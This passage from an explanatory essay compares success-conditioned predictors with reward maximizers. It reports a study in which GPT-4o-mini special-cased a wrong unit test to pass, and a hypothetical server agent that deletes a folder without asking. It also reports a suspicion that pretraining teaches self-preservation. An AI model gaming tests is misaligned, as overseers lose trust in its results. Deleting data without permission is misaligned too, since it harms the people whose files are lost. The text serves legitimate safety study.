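which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a target of 50 percent, a mistake costs 1 point, and at 90 percent it costs 9. (For 75 percent the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

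Such a penalty will stop a maximizer from guessing birthdays, but its effect on a success-conditioned predictor also depends on how success is defined. If the penalty is 1 point and success still means a score above zero, "I don't know" never succeeds, and the predictor guesses every time, as before. With Russo's faithful labels, "I don't know" succeeds half the time and a guess succeeds once in 365, so the predictor guesses in about 0.5 percent of cases.

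Kalai and colleagues also describe questions whose meaning depends on something outside the conversation. For example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. If most users mean mobile phones, an agent that never asks which kind they mean will often succeed, and a record of its successes will make asking seem unnecessary.

### Training only on honest successes

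*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tests whether developers can prevent faked success by removing every fake from the training data. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass all the tests only by cheating, which meant writing a special case for the wrong one. When told to pass the tests at any cost, it cheated 28 percent of the time.

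The researchers gave the model an instruction that encouraged cheating, took ten answers to each problem, and selected honest ones. They removed by hand two or three cheats that an automatic judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these honest answers without the instruction, and it cheated significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction in the training examples, cheating fell.

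The answers included the model's written reasoning, which probably explains the result. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. In one case, the task was to write a program that finds the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning included the idea of adding a condition to match the wrong answer, but the final program was correct. Training on such an example reinforces both the correct program and the habit of looking for ways around the tests.

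Exact success conditioning on the final answer would have reduced cheating to zero. The experiment had a different result because it took successful examples from one base policy and used them to train another. The honest answers came from a model that had been told to cheat, and the developers trained another model, without that instruction, to imitate them. When the instruction was left in, the setup was closer to ordinary success conditioning, and cheating fell as the formula predicts.

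The effect also depends on how much a model already cheats. GPT-4o cheated more after training on the same examples, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. In every model, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why the leading models cheat today. The experiment does show that training can pass on something that even a perfect check on outcomes misses.

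Commercial models rarely fit either design. Developers first train them to predict human text, then to imitate selected answers, and then to earn reward. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suspect that the first stage teaches human drives such as self-preservation and that training for reward strengthens them. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded the scope of their tasks therefore can't be attributed to prediction alone or reward alone.

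### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and gave a more formal version in 2026. Scientist AI estimates probabilities such as P(harm | action) and leaves the choice of action to a separate program that people can inspect. It doesn't ask what a successful person would do, whereas a success-conditioned predictor starts from P(action | success).

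The design also changes what the model learns from text. If a website states that a medicine works, the training data record that the website made this claim. Whether the medicine works is a separate statement, and the model estimates its probability from all the evidence. An operator can then ask for the probability that something is true, instead of what an expert would write. The author's identity matters much less under this design, since a persuasive document by a deceptive AI would count only as one more claim. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, and the predictor estimates the probability of each.

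The model is trained on a fixed dataset. It is never rewarded for what happens after people read its predictions, and developers must not choose between versions of it based on their effects in the world. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested. It may predict that forecasting a bank's failure would cause a panic, but nothing in its training favours forecasts that cause or prevent panics.

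A guardrail between the predictor and the world compares the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing, and blocks the action when the difference between their logarithms exceeds a threshold. If the chance of a permanent loss on the server is 0.1 percent when the agent does nothing, a threshold of 1 would allow actions with a risk of up to about 0.27 percent. Deleting a folder without asking has a 5 percent risk, so the guardrail would block it, even on the night when the owner doesn't reply. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar check on an agent trying to install a software update, and recommends adding controls that don't depend on the same predictor.

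Bengio and colleagues support the design with a bound that resembles the prior bound. At each level of accuracy, let R be the largest share of possible predictors that would be dangerous behind the guardrail, and let C be the most by which training can increase that share. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous (R) and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common (C), the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a prediction for its consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

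These arguments are about numbers that nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but they don't yet have a complete algorithm for it. Their bound also excludes mistakes from lack of data, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters here because a program that queries the predictor for the action most likely to succeed, and then takes it, maximizes the success rate. The guardrail limits that program only for harms that someone thought to ask about, whereas the prior bound also covers harms that nobody listed.

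### Weighing the failures

Whether a gamble or an unsafe base policy is the greater danger depends largely on how rare the requested success is, how much chance outside the system's control affects the outcome, whether losses can be reversed, and how often the system repeats the choice or the training.

| Use | Rarity of success | Outside chance | Losses | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a text that a person checks | Low | Little | A reader can discard the text | Invented details and other ordinary human or model errors |
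| Writing a proof or program that a computer checks | Sometimes high | Little | Usually reversible | Faked success |
| Answering questions of fact | Varies | Much, if the model doesn't know the answer | Often correctable | Confident guessing |
| Planning research beyond what people have achieved | Very high | Little in the writing, much in the execution | Possibly permanent | An untrustworthy author, or a plan that succeeds by dangerous means |
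| Running an agent on a system with backups | Low | Much | Mostly reversible | Small gambles that become habits |
| Running an agent whose actions can't be undone | Low at first, high after something goes wrong | Much | Permanent | Gambles whose losses the success criterion leaves out |

The rarity of the requested result matters most for documents. If the request is for competent work, the implied author stays similar to the people who wrote the training data, and a reader can judge the work. With very ambitious research, the reader may be unable to tell a sound plan from a manipulative one, so human review protects much less than it does for a letter or a short program. Asking for less ambitious work is the most dependable remedy, but it gives up the work for which people would most want a more capable system.

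Chance and reversibility matter more for agents. The agent on the server can destroy a folder without imitating a strange author or having a hostile goal, because ordinary people in its data deleted without asking and it usually worked. For this kind of task, an accurate penalty for permanent losses protects better than staying close to human behaviour. If nobody can specify that penalty, a success-conditioned agent is safer in a single round, with losses of 0.75 percent against 5 percent for an agent that maximizes the success rate.

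That advantage shrinks if the company repeatedly retrains the agent on its own successes. Each round multiplies the odds of deleting at once by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The share of runs in which the agent deletes at once rises from 10 percent to 53 percent after five rounds and 92 percent after ten, when permanent losses reach 4.6 percent. Keeping deleted folders for 30 days would make nearly all of these losses reversible, however the agent chooses its actions.
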